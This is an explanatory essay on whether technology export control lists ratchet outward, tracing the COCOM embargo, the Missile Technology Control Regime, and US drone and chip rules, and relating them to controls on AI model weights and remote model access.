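# Do technology export controls ratchet outward, and what does that mean for controls on AI model weights?

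## What is a technology control list, and what would count as a ratchet?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, encryption software and computer chips. Permission for a particular export is called a license, and a control list is the published catalogue of items that need one. Many scholars hold that these lists work like a ratchet, meaning that governments widen them in a crisis and afterwards narrow them only part of the way. If they are right, this pattern bears on how far the controls that the United States has been writing for artificial intelligence since 2022 will spread.

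### One drone, from classification to license

Suppose a US company makes a survey drone that can fly for two hours, beyond its pilot's sight, and a mapping firm in Chile wants to buy one. The sale comes under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS gives the company a series of steps to follow, most of which concern what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

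The company first looks for the drone on the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use items, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The drone's number is 9A012. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion and the A for equipment (a D would mean software, and an E technology, meaning know-how). The last three digits, 012, fall between 000 and 099, the range for national security controls. An item that fits no entry is labeled EAR99 and in many cases needs no license.

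Many entries apply only above a technical threshold, so an item can fit a heading without being controlled. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, printed the text of 9A012 as it stood in January 2026. The entry covered drones built to fly beyond the operator's unaided sight if they could stay up for an hour or more, so a drone of this kind that could fly for two hours was controlled. Those that could stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour were covered only if they could also hold steady in gusts of 46.3 km/h.

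The next step is to check the destination. Each entry has one or more reasons for control, and each reason corresponds to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for nearly every country. An X where the row and column meet means the exporter needs a license. At the start of 2026, the two-hour drone fell under a national security column with an X for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, so the sale to Chile needed a license.

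The company might still have avoided applying for a license by using a license exception, a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. Otherwise, officials decide the case, and their default policy can matter as much as the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *UAV Policy FAQs* describe a January 2021 change for certain large drones, officially called unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), that fly slower than 800 km/h. BIS moved from a policy of denial to judging each application case by case, and the drones kept the same ECCN.

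The end user and the end use can override all of this. Exporters have to check the buyer against the government's lists of restricted parties. BIS also requires a license for an item that would otherwise need none if the exporter knows it will be used in a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program, or for missiles to deliver such weapons, in countries that the regulations name. This is a catch-all control, which depends on the end use or the end user and applies even to items on no list.

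In a rule that took effect on August 13, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) raised the endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours and dropped the wind test. A two-hour drone with a range under 300 km can now go to Chile without a license, as long as it carries none of the advanced cameras, lasers or navigation gear that BIS controls separately. The law firm WSGR lists the destinations that still require a license as Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine.

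Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, another law firm's account, attributes the change partly to foreign availability, meaning that the target can get a comparable item from a source outside the controls. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a review of US export controls, took a stricter definition from a 1979 act, under which adversaries had to be able to get enough of the item to meet their military needs.

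### Allied lists and rules that reach abroad

A control by one country achieves little if its allies sell the same thing, so governments have long coordinated their lists. The United States and its allies ran the embargo on the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee (COCOM) from about 1950 to 1994. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996. Members keep a common list, but each decides which exports to license. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement made in 1987, covers missiles and drones and is strictest about those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

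Agreement among many governments is slow. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Wassenaar takes three years on average to produce a new or revised control, and Russia, a member, can block any proposal on its own. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave BIS a mandate to act faster and alone on emerging technologies, and the agency has several instruments to do this.

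The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS used it to assert authority over chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a license, without adding an entry to any list. In 2025, during a trade dispute with China, the US government used such letters to restrict exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics. CSIS sees no clear national security relevance in ethane.

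An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's legal definition, *§ 734.13 Export*, includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A US laboratory may need a license to show controlled designs to a foreign engineer. This part of the definition does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

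### Sending a model and letting someone use it

Today's AI models are stored as large files of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's output on vast amounts of data. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how to combine them, make up a working model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It can serve as a threshold, as endurance does for drones, but it measures what went into the model and gives little direct information about what the model can do. BIS has written one entry for weights, 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

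Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable chips can run the model, alter it and pass it on without further contact with the developer, who cannot recall the copy. Developers of open-weight models intend this and let anyone download the weights. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with the developer, and customers use the model by remote access, sending requests over a network and receiving answers. The provider can keep records, refuse a request or close an account, after which the customer keeps only the answers already received.

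Export law developed around things that cross borders, so it applies fairly easily to a weight file sent abroad but less easily to remote use of a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry had relied. In them, BIS held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Commerce Department departed from that position in June 2026, in an is-informed letter to the AI developer Anthropic that treated access to two of its models as requiring a license for any foreign person anywhere.

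Chips raise the same problem, because a customer can rent time on a chip that never leaves its data center. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to control remote use of advanced chips more like it already controls shipping them (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

### Higgs's ratchet

The idea of a ratchet comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, who in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) tried to explain why the US government grew so much in the twentieth century. He saw the same sequence in the world wars and the Great Depression. Government grows at an ordinary pace until a crisis, then suddenly much faster. It stays large for a while and shrinks after the crisis, but it remains larger than it was before and grows from there.

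Casual use of the word "ratchet" can miss two parts of Higgs's definition. Government must shrink after the crisis, so a government that only ever grows does not show a ratchet. It must also remain larger than it would have been without the crisis, since some growth would have happened anyway. If government returns to that path some years later, the crisis had only a temporary effect.

Higgs explained the expansion by hidden costs. A government that needs soldiers can hire them at the wage they ask, which makes the cost visible to everyone, or draft them, which shifts much of the cost to the draftees and keeps it out of the budget. Officials under pressure to act prefer the method that hides the cost. Export controls seem to fit this explanation. A government could keep a machine out of a rival's hands by buying up the supply, but a license requirement can do the same with some paperwork,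 and the exporter bears the cost of the lost sales.

He attributed the incomplete return partly to the usual explanation, that agencies and the firms that benefit from them resist cuts, but he gave more weight to learning. People who live through emergency powers find that the feared consequences did not arrive, officials get better at running the controls, and views of what a government may reasonably do have shifted by the time the emergency ends.

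Economists were often unpersuaded. Some treated wars and depressions as outliers around a long-run trend. Others looked for a lasting jump in public spending, did not always find one, and concluded that Higgs was wrong. He replied in a later essay, the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that his subject had always included the scope and power of government, for which there is no convenient data series. That is a fair reply, and export controls support it, since they add almost nothing to public spending however broad they become. But it also makes the claim harder to refute, because someone who can choose the measure after seeing the history will nearly always find something that failed to shrink.

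### Four measures of scope, and a test

The remedy is to fix the measures beforehand. The scope of a control regime has four parts: items, thresholds, reach and legal powers.

Items are the entries on the list. They are the easiest part to count and probably the poorest guide.

Thresholds can change a great deal while the number of entries stays the same. In June 2002 the Australia Group, an arrangement among 33 countries against the spread of chemical and biological weapons, agreed to lower the capacity at which fermenters are controlled from 100 liters to 20. The US rule implementing this change, reproduced in the legal database vLex, altered a figure in an existing entry. Even an unchanged threshold can cover more products as they improve. By 2026, according to Steptoe, entry 9A012 covered most of the drones on the commercial market.

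A control's reach is the set of countries, persons, end uses and foreign-made goods it applies to. One way to measure reach is to count additions to the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license for items they could otherwise buy freely. CSIS counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added per year from 2014 to 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Another way is to look at which countries a control covers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule added license requirements for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain transactions with US-headquartered companies.

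Legal powers are what officials may do without going back to the legislature. This measure includes the 2018 act and the 0Y521 series, a holding class on the US list where BIS can place an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent classification. A power counts even in years when nobody uses it, because it determines how quickly the other three measures can change next time.

The four can change in opposite directions. Suppose a country controls exports of ten kinds of machine tool to five hostile states, so that 50 combinations of tool and destination need a license. Foreign firms begin to sell four of the tools, and the government removes those four from its list. In the same year it discovers smuggling through third countries and extends the controls on the remaining six tools to 40 states. The government can truthfully say it has cut the list by 40 percent, but exporters now need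 a license for 240 combinations. If it then claims authority over foreign tools that contain its parts, the controls widen again without any change to the list.

The August 2026 drone rule is a milder, real example. It narrowed the controls a good deal by loosening the threshold, but it also widened their reach a little. WSGR expects significant benefits for many in the industry. Drones with too little endurance for the old 9A012 had been in a lightly controlled entry or in none at all, and the rule moved those that can fly beyond the operator's sight into 9A012. This subjected them to restrictions on military users and uses in Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

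There is a ratchet if scope falls only part of the way back to its earlier level after the shock has passed. If scope returns fully, there is no ratchet. If it never falls, that is plain growth, which may have other causes. This test applies to each measure separately.

The test is hard to apply for two reasons. First, when technology improves quickly, the old threshold is a bad baseline, and it is better to compare how much ordinary trade the control covers before and after. A threshold that rises tenfold while products improve a hundredfold has become stricter. Second, somebody has to decide when the shock is over. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, which gives the Cold War embargo a reasonably clear end. The rivalry between the United States and China that prompted the controls on AI chips has no such date, so for those controls the test can so far show only which measures have moved,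 and in which direction.

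## Did the COCOM embargo list grow or shrink between 1949 and 1994?

COCOM's embargo list both grew and shrank. It more than tripled between late 1949 and early 1952, but by 1958 COCOM's members had cut it to less than half its peak. It then grew by about a third and stayed around 150 items until the mid-1970s. In 1990 and 1991 the members removed roughly two thirds of the remaining industrial entries.

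People who have studied COCOM disagree about whether its controls expanded or shrank overall. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on what the embargo can teach about today's controls on China, concludes that a control regime expands over time. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress while COCOM was still operating, found an overall trend toward looser controls. The two differ partly because the article largely describes expansion in what US officials controlled or wanted to control, while the Office of Technology Assessment looked at what the allies had agreed to.

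### How long the list was

COCOM kept its list secret, so the researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated its length from sources that included members' published national lists and private interviews. The Office of Technology Assessment printed their results. The table uses their figures up to 1976, except for 1959, which comes from the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's record of US diplomacy. The 1979 count is from *Export Controls* (1979), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office. The June 1990 count is from the trade publication Tech Monitor. The last two rows are calculations from that count, and the final row also uses the percentages in the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (1991).

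| Date | Items on the embargo list | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| November 1951 | 270 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| January 1952 | 285 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| March 1954 | 265 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| August 1954 | 170 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| March 1958 | 181 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| July 1958 | 118 | Office of Technology Assessment |
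| October 1959 | 120 | Office of the Historian |
| August 1965 | 161 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| September 1969 | 156 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| September 1972 | 151 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| March 1976 | 149 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| March 1979 | 105 (industrial list only) | GAO |
| June 1990 | 116 (industrial list only) | Tech Monitor |
| July 1990 | 86 (industrial list only) | Calculated from Tech Monitor |
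| September 1991 | About 40 (industrial list only) | Calculated from White House |

These counts are rough. COCOM did not revise its list between 1976 and 1979, so the counts of 149 and 105 describe much the same list. GAO left out munitions and atomic energy items, which may or may not explain the whole difference.

Items also varied widely in scope, from a bolt to a whole technology. *Comparison of Selected Items in Japanese Export Control List* (1952), prepared by US officials, matches a Japanese entry for all fertilizers and their materials with an entry for three chemicals on COCOM's list for China. Each counts as one item. GAO describes an entry that accounted for about half of all export control cases in 1978 because it embargoed virtually everything of its kind, with exceptions listed in notes. Broadening one of those exceptions could have freed more trade than deleting ten minor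 entries.

### Korea and the stricter list for China

The United States began requiring licenses for exports to Europe in March 1948 and wanted its allies to do the same. In early 1949 Britain and France drew up a joint list, based on the American lists but much less comprehensive, according to the CFEP Drafting Group's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret US staff study. COCOM began work in early 1950 on an informal understanding, with no treaty and no power to punish members.

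COCOM depended on American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Congress passed the Battle Act of 1951, which provided for ending aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, though no president ever ended aid under it.

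The list grew from 86 items to 285 in a little over two years, surely in large part because of the Korean War. But 86 is an unreliable baseline, because the allies were still negotiating in November 1949 and did not approve COCOM's first lists until May 1950. The list would probably have grown somewhat even without the war.

The 285 items were those under full embargo, which members agreed not to sell to the Soviet bloc without COCOM's permission. Members could export goods on a second list only in fixed quantities. They could sell goods on a third list freely, but had to track who used them and report the sale.

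China, which was fighting in Korea, faced tougher rules than the Soviet Union. *List of Export Control Lists*, an inventory in the CIA's archive, describes a China embargo list made up of the first two COCOM lists, most of the third and 35 further categories. China therefore could not buy some machines that the Soviet Union could buy in limited numbers. Japan promised a still broader embargo in September 1952, when it agreed with the United States to cover everything on any international list or on the US security lists, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1952).

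The gap between the two sets of rules became known as the China differential. In July 1954 one British member of Parliament called it meaningless to embargo goods to China that Russia could buy, and another asked how much was reaching China through the Soviet bloc. In 1957 Britain relaxed its China controls to the Soviet level without waiting for agreement. GAO, which does not name Britain, found that the other COCOM governments went along because they saw no alternative, although the United States was still providing significant aid.

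The allies dropped their extra controls on China within a few years of the Korean armistice, returning to the level they applied to the Soviet Union, but the United States kept its own ban on trade with China.

The differential later returned in China's favor. In 1979 West German officials feared that COCOM might disintegrate if it treated China better than the Soviet Union. Its members began doing so in 1981, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report, and COCOM survived. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, the members stopped easing controls specifically for China.

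### The cuts of 1954 and 1958

By 1954 Western Europe had recovered enough to have surplus goods to sell, and American aid was falling. British Prime Minister Winston Churchill argued that trade would ease tensions between East and West. According to the CFEP Drafting Group, the allies also wanted a shorter, simpler list because they could enforce it better.

In July 1954 Peter Thorneycroft, the British trade minister, told Parliament that on August 16 the embargo list would shrink from about 250 items to 170, and the list of goods under quantity limits from 90 to 20 (Hansard 1954). Another 60 items would stay on a watch list. The American staff study gives earlier totals of about 260 items for the embargo list and about 100 for the watch list. By its figures, the three lists together shrank from about 450 items to about 250.

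In Parliament, Harold Wilson, a future prime minister, objected that the numbers "may mean nothing or very little". Another member asked whether cutting a third of the items meant freeing a third of the value. Thorneycroft said the two were hard to compare, partly because COCOM's members had also redefined some of the remaining items, which would itself help trade.

The same agreement that shortened the list also expanded the legal powers used to enforce it. Countries that had let goods pass freely through their territory to the Soviet bloc promised to control that transit. Britain, which already did so, agreed to control its merchants' deals with the bloc in goods located abroad.

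The second big cut came in the summer of 1958, after five months of argument. According to Time's *Cutting the List*, the members reduced the embargo list from 181 items to 118 and dropped all quantity limits. They lifted the embargo on all kinds of trucks, civil aircraft, industrial diamonds, petroleum refinery equipment, turbines and diesel engines. The 63-item drop is an imprecise measure, but the cut was real because these were large classes of industrial goods.

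By July 1958 the list had lost 167 of the 199 items it had gained since November 1949, or 84 percent. Under a strict reading of the test, the remaining 16 percent counts as a ratchet, but given the weak baseline, it is at most a small one.

### Unanimity, and why the cuts stopped

COCOM's members reviewed the list every few years and could change it only by unanimous consent. GAO describes this rule as a guarantee that the United States could veto any weakening of the controls. In the review that began in October 1959, for example, the members deleted five items, added five that the United States had proposed, and redefined or left alone another 44. They could not agree on five electronics items.

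Two of the five items, including radar and navigation equipment, mattered particularly to Britain, and the United States was willing to loosen their definitions. It considered the other three, all communications equipment, to be of great value to Soviet air defense. Most other members wanted to allow sales of these three for nonstrategic uses and notify COCOM afterwards. The United States insisted on consultation beforehand, which the others expected it to use to object to most sales. France then refused to accept the compromise on the first two items without a settlement on the other three. Because there was no unanimous decision, all five stayed under embargo.

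The rule made it hard to remove items from the list, but also hard to add them. Between 1965 and 1976 the count fell only from 161 to 149. The earlier rise, from 118 in 1958 to 161 in 1965, is harder to explain because COCOM published nothing about its reviews. The members may have added items or split existing ones.

By the late 1970s, some items stayed on the list for administrative reasons. GAO followed the American preparations for the 1978–79 review. Technical groups from several agencies were supposed to recommend deletions, but the work had no budget and members had to do it on top of their regular jobs. Most groups finished about two months late. One recommended deleting an item of limited use that some Communist countries could already make. Officials drafted the proposal but ran out of time to submit it. No other government had raised the item, so the review's rules barred any discussion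 of it, and GAO expected it to stay on the list.

Keeping an entry took no work while deleting one took a lot, so nobody needed to resist cuts of this kind the way agencies and firms do in Higgs's account.

### Exceptions

Governments that could not get an item removed from the list could ask COCOM to permit a particular sale, and in the 1970s they often did. COCOM considered 1,380 requests in 1974 and refused 12. In 1977 it considered 1,087 and refused 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The value of approved exceptions rose far faster than inflation, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, while the list itself barely changed.

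American firms used the exceptions procedure most, accounting for 2,178 of the 4,423 exceptions that COCOM approved from 1971 to 1975. One likely reason is that computers made up much of the trade under exceptions (63 percent of its value in 1977), and the United States was often the preferred or only supplier. The allies noticed that the United States, the strictest member, also requested the most exceptions.

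They also complained about delay. COCOM's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions. GAO sampled foreign requests from 1977, and 45 of them needed no separate US license and had usable records. The United States held these up for an average of 36 days, while the slowest other member in each case held them up for an average of less than one day. The United States also required its own license whenever a foreign firm resold American parts, which no other member did, and those requests took more than three times as long to decide. Some foreign firms began to replace American components to avoid the wait.

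Members had other ways around the list. They could ship less advanced versions of listed items and report the sales afterwards. GAO put these shipments at about $100 million a year, and the reports ran an average of 18 months late. Members could also declare that the national interest required a sale that COCOM had refused, and did so about 12 times in 30 years.

The controls of the mid-1970s were looser than the 149 entries on the 1976 list suggest, because a count of items leaves out the exceptions that members approved. The controls stayed looser only as long as members were willing to approve them.

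### From products to know-how

In 1976 the Bucy Report, written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed a different way to draw up the list. It argued that the government should focus less on finished products and more on the ability to make them, because a country that learns how to manufacture computers can make as many as it needs. The report recommended controls on design and manufacturing know-how, key production equipment, and complete factories sold ready to run.

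The Pentagon then compiled a Militarily Critical Technologies List, organized around 15 broad areas such as software, sensors and underwater systems. Congress endorsed the approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979.

Some officials expected the change to shorten the list, since a government that guarded know-how could stop controlling many of the products. Others doubted that controls on know-how could replace controls on products. The allies strongly disliked the idea. Several governments said they had legal authority over equipment but not know-how, and European officials generally thought that nobody could separate a technology from the product that embodied it.

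The turn to controlling know-how probably widened American export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that it did, because the same manufacturing knowledge serves civilian and military purposes and no clear line separates the two. The industrial list grew from 105 categories in 1979 to 116 in 1990, which is consistent with this argument, although the growth was modest for such a tense decade.

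Most of the tightening happened without adding entries to the list. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter denied all pending and future licenses for technology exports to it, and the COCOM members agreed to request no more exceptions for Soviet buyers while the occupation lasted. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) describes how the Reagan administration then widened the range of controlled technologies, gave the Defense Department a bigger part in licensing, and pressed the allies to keep to the common list. The administration had good evidence for its alarm, because a Soviet double agent had given French intelligence a list of the Western technology Moscow sought for 1979 to 1981.

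The administration overreached when it tried to extend American law to other countries. After Poland imposed martial law, it restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, including sales by American subsidiaries abroad and by foreign companies that used American parts. Britain and France passed laws forbidding companies in their territory from complying. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the quarrel made the leading allies suspicious of American motives for years, and no other country later agreed to require licenses for resale.

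### Toshiba and Kongsberg

By the mid-1980s, pressure was growing to loosen the controls. In 1985 Congress removed license requirements for some low-technology exports to COCOM countries. In 1987 a National Academies panel reported that US firms had shipped about $62 billion of manufactured goods under individual licenses in 1985, some 40 percent of all US manufactured exports. A consultant to the panel estimated that controls cost the economy about $9.3 billion that year. Wallerstein and Snyder thought these findings had made a thorough reappraisal possible.

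Two months later the press reported that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment. The equipment could move a cutter along nine axes under computer control, which suited it to shaping submarine propellers. Soviet submarines had become quieter and harder for NATO to track. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and Japanese television showed the scene for months.

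The sale already violated COCOM's rules, so the case exposed a failure of enforcement rather than a gap in the list. The case mainly stopped the list from shrinking. Serious talk of liberalizing controls ended for the rest of the Reagan years. The trade act that Congress passed in 1988 cut some license requirements and called for fewer items on the US list, but it also strengthened enforcement and penalized those involved in the sale.

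The embargo's overall effect on the Soviet military is uncertain. Philip Hanson, in a study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's difficulty absorbing and spreading the technology it did obtain.

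### The collapse of the list, 1990 to 1994

In January 1990, with Communist governments falling across Eastern Europe, President Bush ordered a review of the controls. COCOM's executive committee agreed in February to streamline them faster and to decide cases in eight weeks instead of 12, a British minister reported in Hansard (1990). In May the White House (1990) proposed eliminating 30 of what it counted as 120 industrial categories, substantially reducing another 13, and replacing the whole list with a much shorter one by the end of the year. A similar British proposal was already circulating, and British officials wanted a list built from the bottom up with no more than 12 categories, according to the National Academies.

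The members met in Paris on June 6 and 7 and agreed to the British proposal for a Core List. They also made immediate cuts, though sources differ on their size. The minister's statement in Hansard (1990) gives 30 items deleted from July 1, while Tech Monitor reported 38 of 116 removed. The White House later reported a 33 percent cut.

The figures are consistent if the larger ones include items whose controls the members eased but did not delete. The members deleted 30 of the 116 categories, or 26 percent. Tech Monitor lists seven more, including robots and cameras, that members could now sell to the Soviet bloc up to the level already allowed for China. That makes 37, one short of 38, which is 33 percent of 116. The missing one may be among the computers, machine tools and telecommunications equipment whose controls the members also revised at the meeting.

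In October 1990 East Germany left the list of proscribed destinations when it united with West Germany, so the embargo's geographic reach was shrinking too. On May 23, 1991, the 17 members approved the Core List, which the White House described as a further 50 percent reduction, to take effect in September. It ended controls on most US computer exports at the time. Halving the 86 categories that had survived the deletions of 1990 gives 43, or 39 if the eight or so that the members had eased are left out first. The industrial list therefore came to about 40 of the old categories, fewer than the 86 items of 1949, though the comparison is loose because the members had thoroughly redrawn the categories.

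Some goods dropped from the list remained under control elsewhere. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, almost all of the 30 categories dropped in July 1990 had uses in nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, which became a concern with Iraq. Under the 1991 agreement, individual countries were to keep controlling any dropped goods that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to carry them. Even so, the list shrank greatly, and the members had agreed to the cuts before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

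COCOM stopped operating on March 31, 1994. According to The IT Law Wiki, its members kept the last control list in force until they had set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, so COCOM's end removed no items from control. It also eliminated the requirement for unanimous consent to individual sales, and with it the veto that the United States had used freely in the 1970s.

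## How have missile technology controls widened and narrowed since 1987?

Missile technology controls widened in the early 1990s. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) extended them from nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones, and the United States, alarmed by Iraq's purchases, began to require licenses for any goods that an exporter knew would help such programs. Since 2020 the United States has unilaterally narrowed its controls on large drones, after failing to persuade the other members to change the regime's rules.

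### Two categories

France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States began talks in 1983. With Canada and Japan, they announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987, according to *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) by Christopher Ford, then a U.S. assistant secretary of state. UAS stands for unmanned aerial systems, or drones. Each member promises to apply common guidelines to a common list, called the annex, through its own laws.

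Category I of the annex covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It also covers their major parts, such as rocket stages and engines, and the factories and know-how for making them. According to the Wisconsin Project, a group that works to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, 500 kg is the presumed weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their purpose. They may make exceptions on "rare occasions", but never for factories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

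Category II covers less sensitive items, including many components with civilian uses, and members have more latitude to approve their export. It also includes complete missiles and drones that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. Neither category covers manned aircraft, so a fighter jet that can carry a nuclear bomb much farther than 300 km is outside the regime.

A missile's category depends on what it is capable of, not on its stated range, because range varies with payload. Under the annex's definitions, reproduced in *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, "capable of" means suitable for a purpose, even if nobody has configured the item for it.

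Consider a hypothetical missile with 4,000 kg of propellant and an airframe and engine that weigh 1,000 kg. The manufacturer gives its range as 250 km with a 1,000 kg warhead, which seems to keep it out of Category I. But with a 500 kg warhead, the same propellant has less weight to push. A rocket's final speed is roughly proportional to the natural logarithm of its full weight divided by its empty weight:

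- With the 1,000 kg warhead, the ratio is 6,000/2,000, or 3, and its logarithm is 1.10.
- With the 500 kg warhead, the ratio is 5,500/1,500, or 3.67, and its logarithm is 1.30.

The lighter warhead makes the missile about 18 percent faster. Ignoring air resistance, range grows with the square of speed, so it rises by about 40 percent, to 350 km, which puts the missile in Category I.

A missile with an advertised range above 300 km can also belong in Category II. For example, a smaller missile with 2,000 kg of propellant and 600 kg of airframe and engine might have an advertised range of 400 km with a 200 kg warhead. By the same calculation, it would fly only about 270 km with a 500 kg warhead, which is below the 300 km threshold for Category I.

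### More weapons, more members

In 1992 the members extended the regime from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). This made the 500 kg figure a less useful guide to danger, because a chemical or biological payload can be much lighter than an early nuclear warhead. The guidelines now apply the strong presumption to deny to missiles of any size if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use them to deliver such weapons. US missile controls also cover some crop-spraying drones, because a drone that can spray more than 20 liters might also spread a chemical or biological agent.

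The regime has grown from seven members to 35. India joined in 2016, and Israel follows the guidelines without being a member, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. China agreed to do the same in 1992.

The annex has grown too. It covers "virtually all key equipment, materials, software, and technology" for making and operating such missiles, according to the regime's handbook, MTCR (2017). Although the annex is an informal list among governments, additions to it have consequences in US law. In 1990 Congress required the president to sanction Americans and foreigners, including companies outside the regime, who trade improperly in annex items, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* describes.

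### The furnaces for Iraq

In 1989 the Consarc Corporation of New Jersey told the Commerce Department that it planned to sell Iraq a furnace that could help a nuclear program. The department replied, apparently by mistake, that the sale needed no license. The furnace could melt titanium for missile nose cones and perhaps plutonium and uranium for bombs. Iraq wanted three more furnaces, two of them from Consarc's British subsidiary, and said it would use them to make artificial limbs for war victims. US officials thought the four together would form a better production line for bomb and missile parts than American nuclear weapons laboratories had.

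Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, told Congress in September 1990 that the sale had nearly gone through. In June, just before the furnaces were due to leave, the State Department alerted the Customs Service, which held them for 20 days. During the hold, on July 1, COCOM's deletion of 30 categories took effect, and the United States removed this type of furnace from its own list.

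The only remaining legal ground for stopping the sale was a rule that required a license if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use an item to make nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department sent Consarc a letter requiring it to get a license, and on July 19, two weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the White House blocked the sale. To do this, the government had to declare that Iraq was going to use the furnace for atomic bombs.

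Milhollin did not think the end-use rule could replace the list. The government had known about the furnaces only because Consarc had asked about them. If Iraq ordered the next one from another company, nobody would have to apply for a license, and nothing would prompt officials to send a letter. Accusing a friendly country such as Pakistan or Israel would also do more diplomatic damage than accusing Iraq had. The gap was wider in most European countries because the COCOM list was their only basis for control, so once COCOM dropped an item, they no longer required a license to sell it to anyone.

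He wanted sensitive goods to stay on the list, but the government extended the end-use rule instead. President Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on December 13, 1990, and three new rules carried it out, according to his report to Congress, reprinted in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). Some of the new controls applied to equipment, chemicals and whole plants that could make chemical or biological weapons. Others applied to any activity that exporters or US citizens "know or are informed" would assist a foreign missile, chemical or biological program.

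These rules turned an exception for nuclear weapons into a general catch-all control. The words "or are informed" also let officials impose a license requirement by letter, as they had done with Consarc and would later do for very different purposes. The White House said the rules would help it head off such dangers early instead of confronting them militarily, as it had in Iraq. The furnaces had exposed the gap in the law, but the war probably did more to close it.

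The new rules arrived while COCOM was cutting its list. The Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* (1991) reported that COCOM's members were expected to stop controlling filament-winding machines, which can make parts for uranium centrifuges, and equipment for testing whether warheads can survive reentry. The president's December announcement also approved several exports of powerful computers, subject to safeguards. The government was controlling fewer listed items but had more power to control unlisted ones. Stewart, in *International Nuclear Trade Controls*, concludes that Iraq prompted better controls, but that they were too limited to deal with the risks of nuclear trade in general.

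The catch-all control remained in place after the crisis, and the MTCR's guidelines now require every member to have one covering unlisted goods that may be intended for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### Large drones and the need for consensus

The threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range has not changed since 1987, but drones have improved so much that large surveillance aircraft such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk now exceed it. Under the guidelines, members should almost never export these aircraft, even unarmed.

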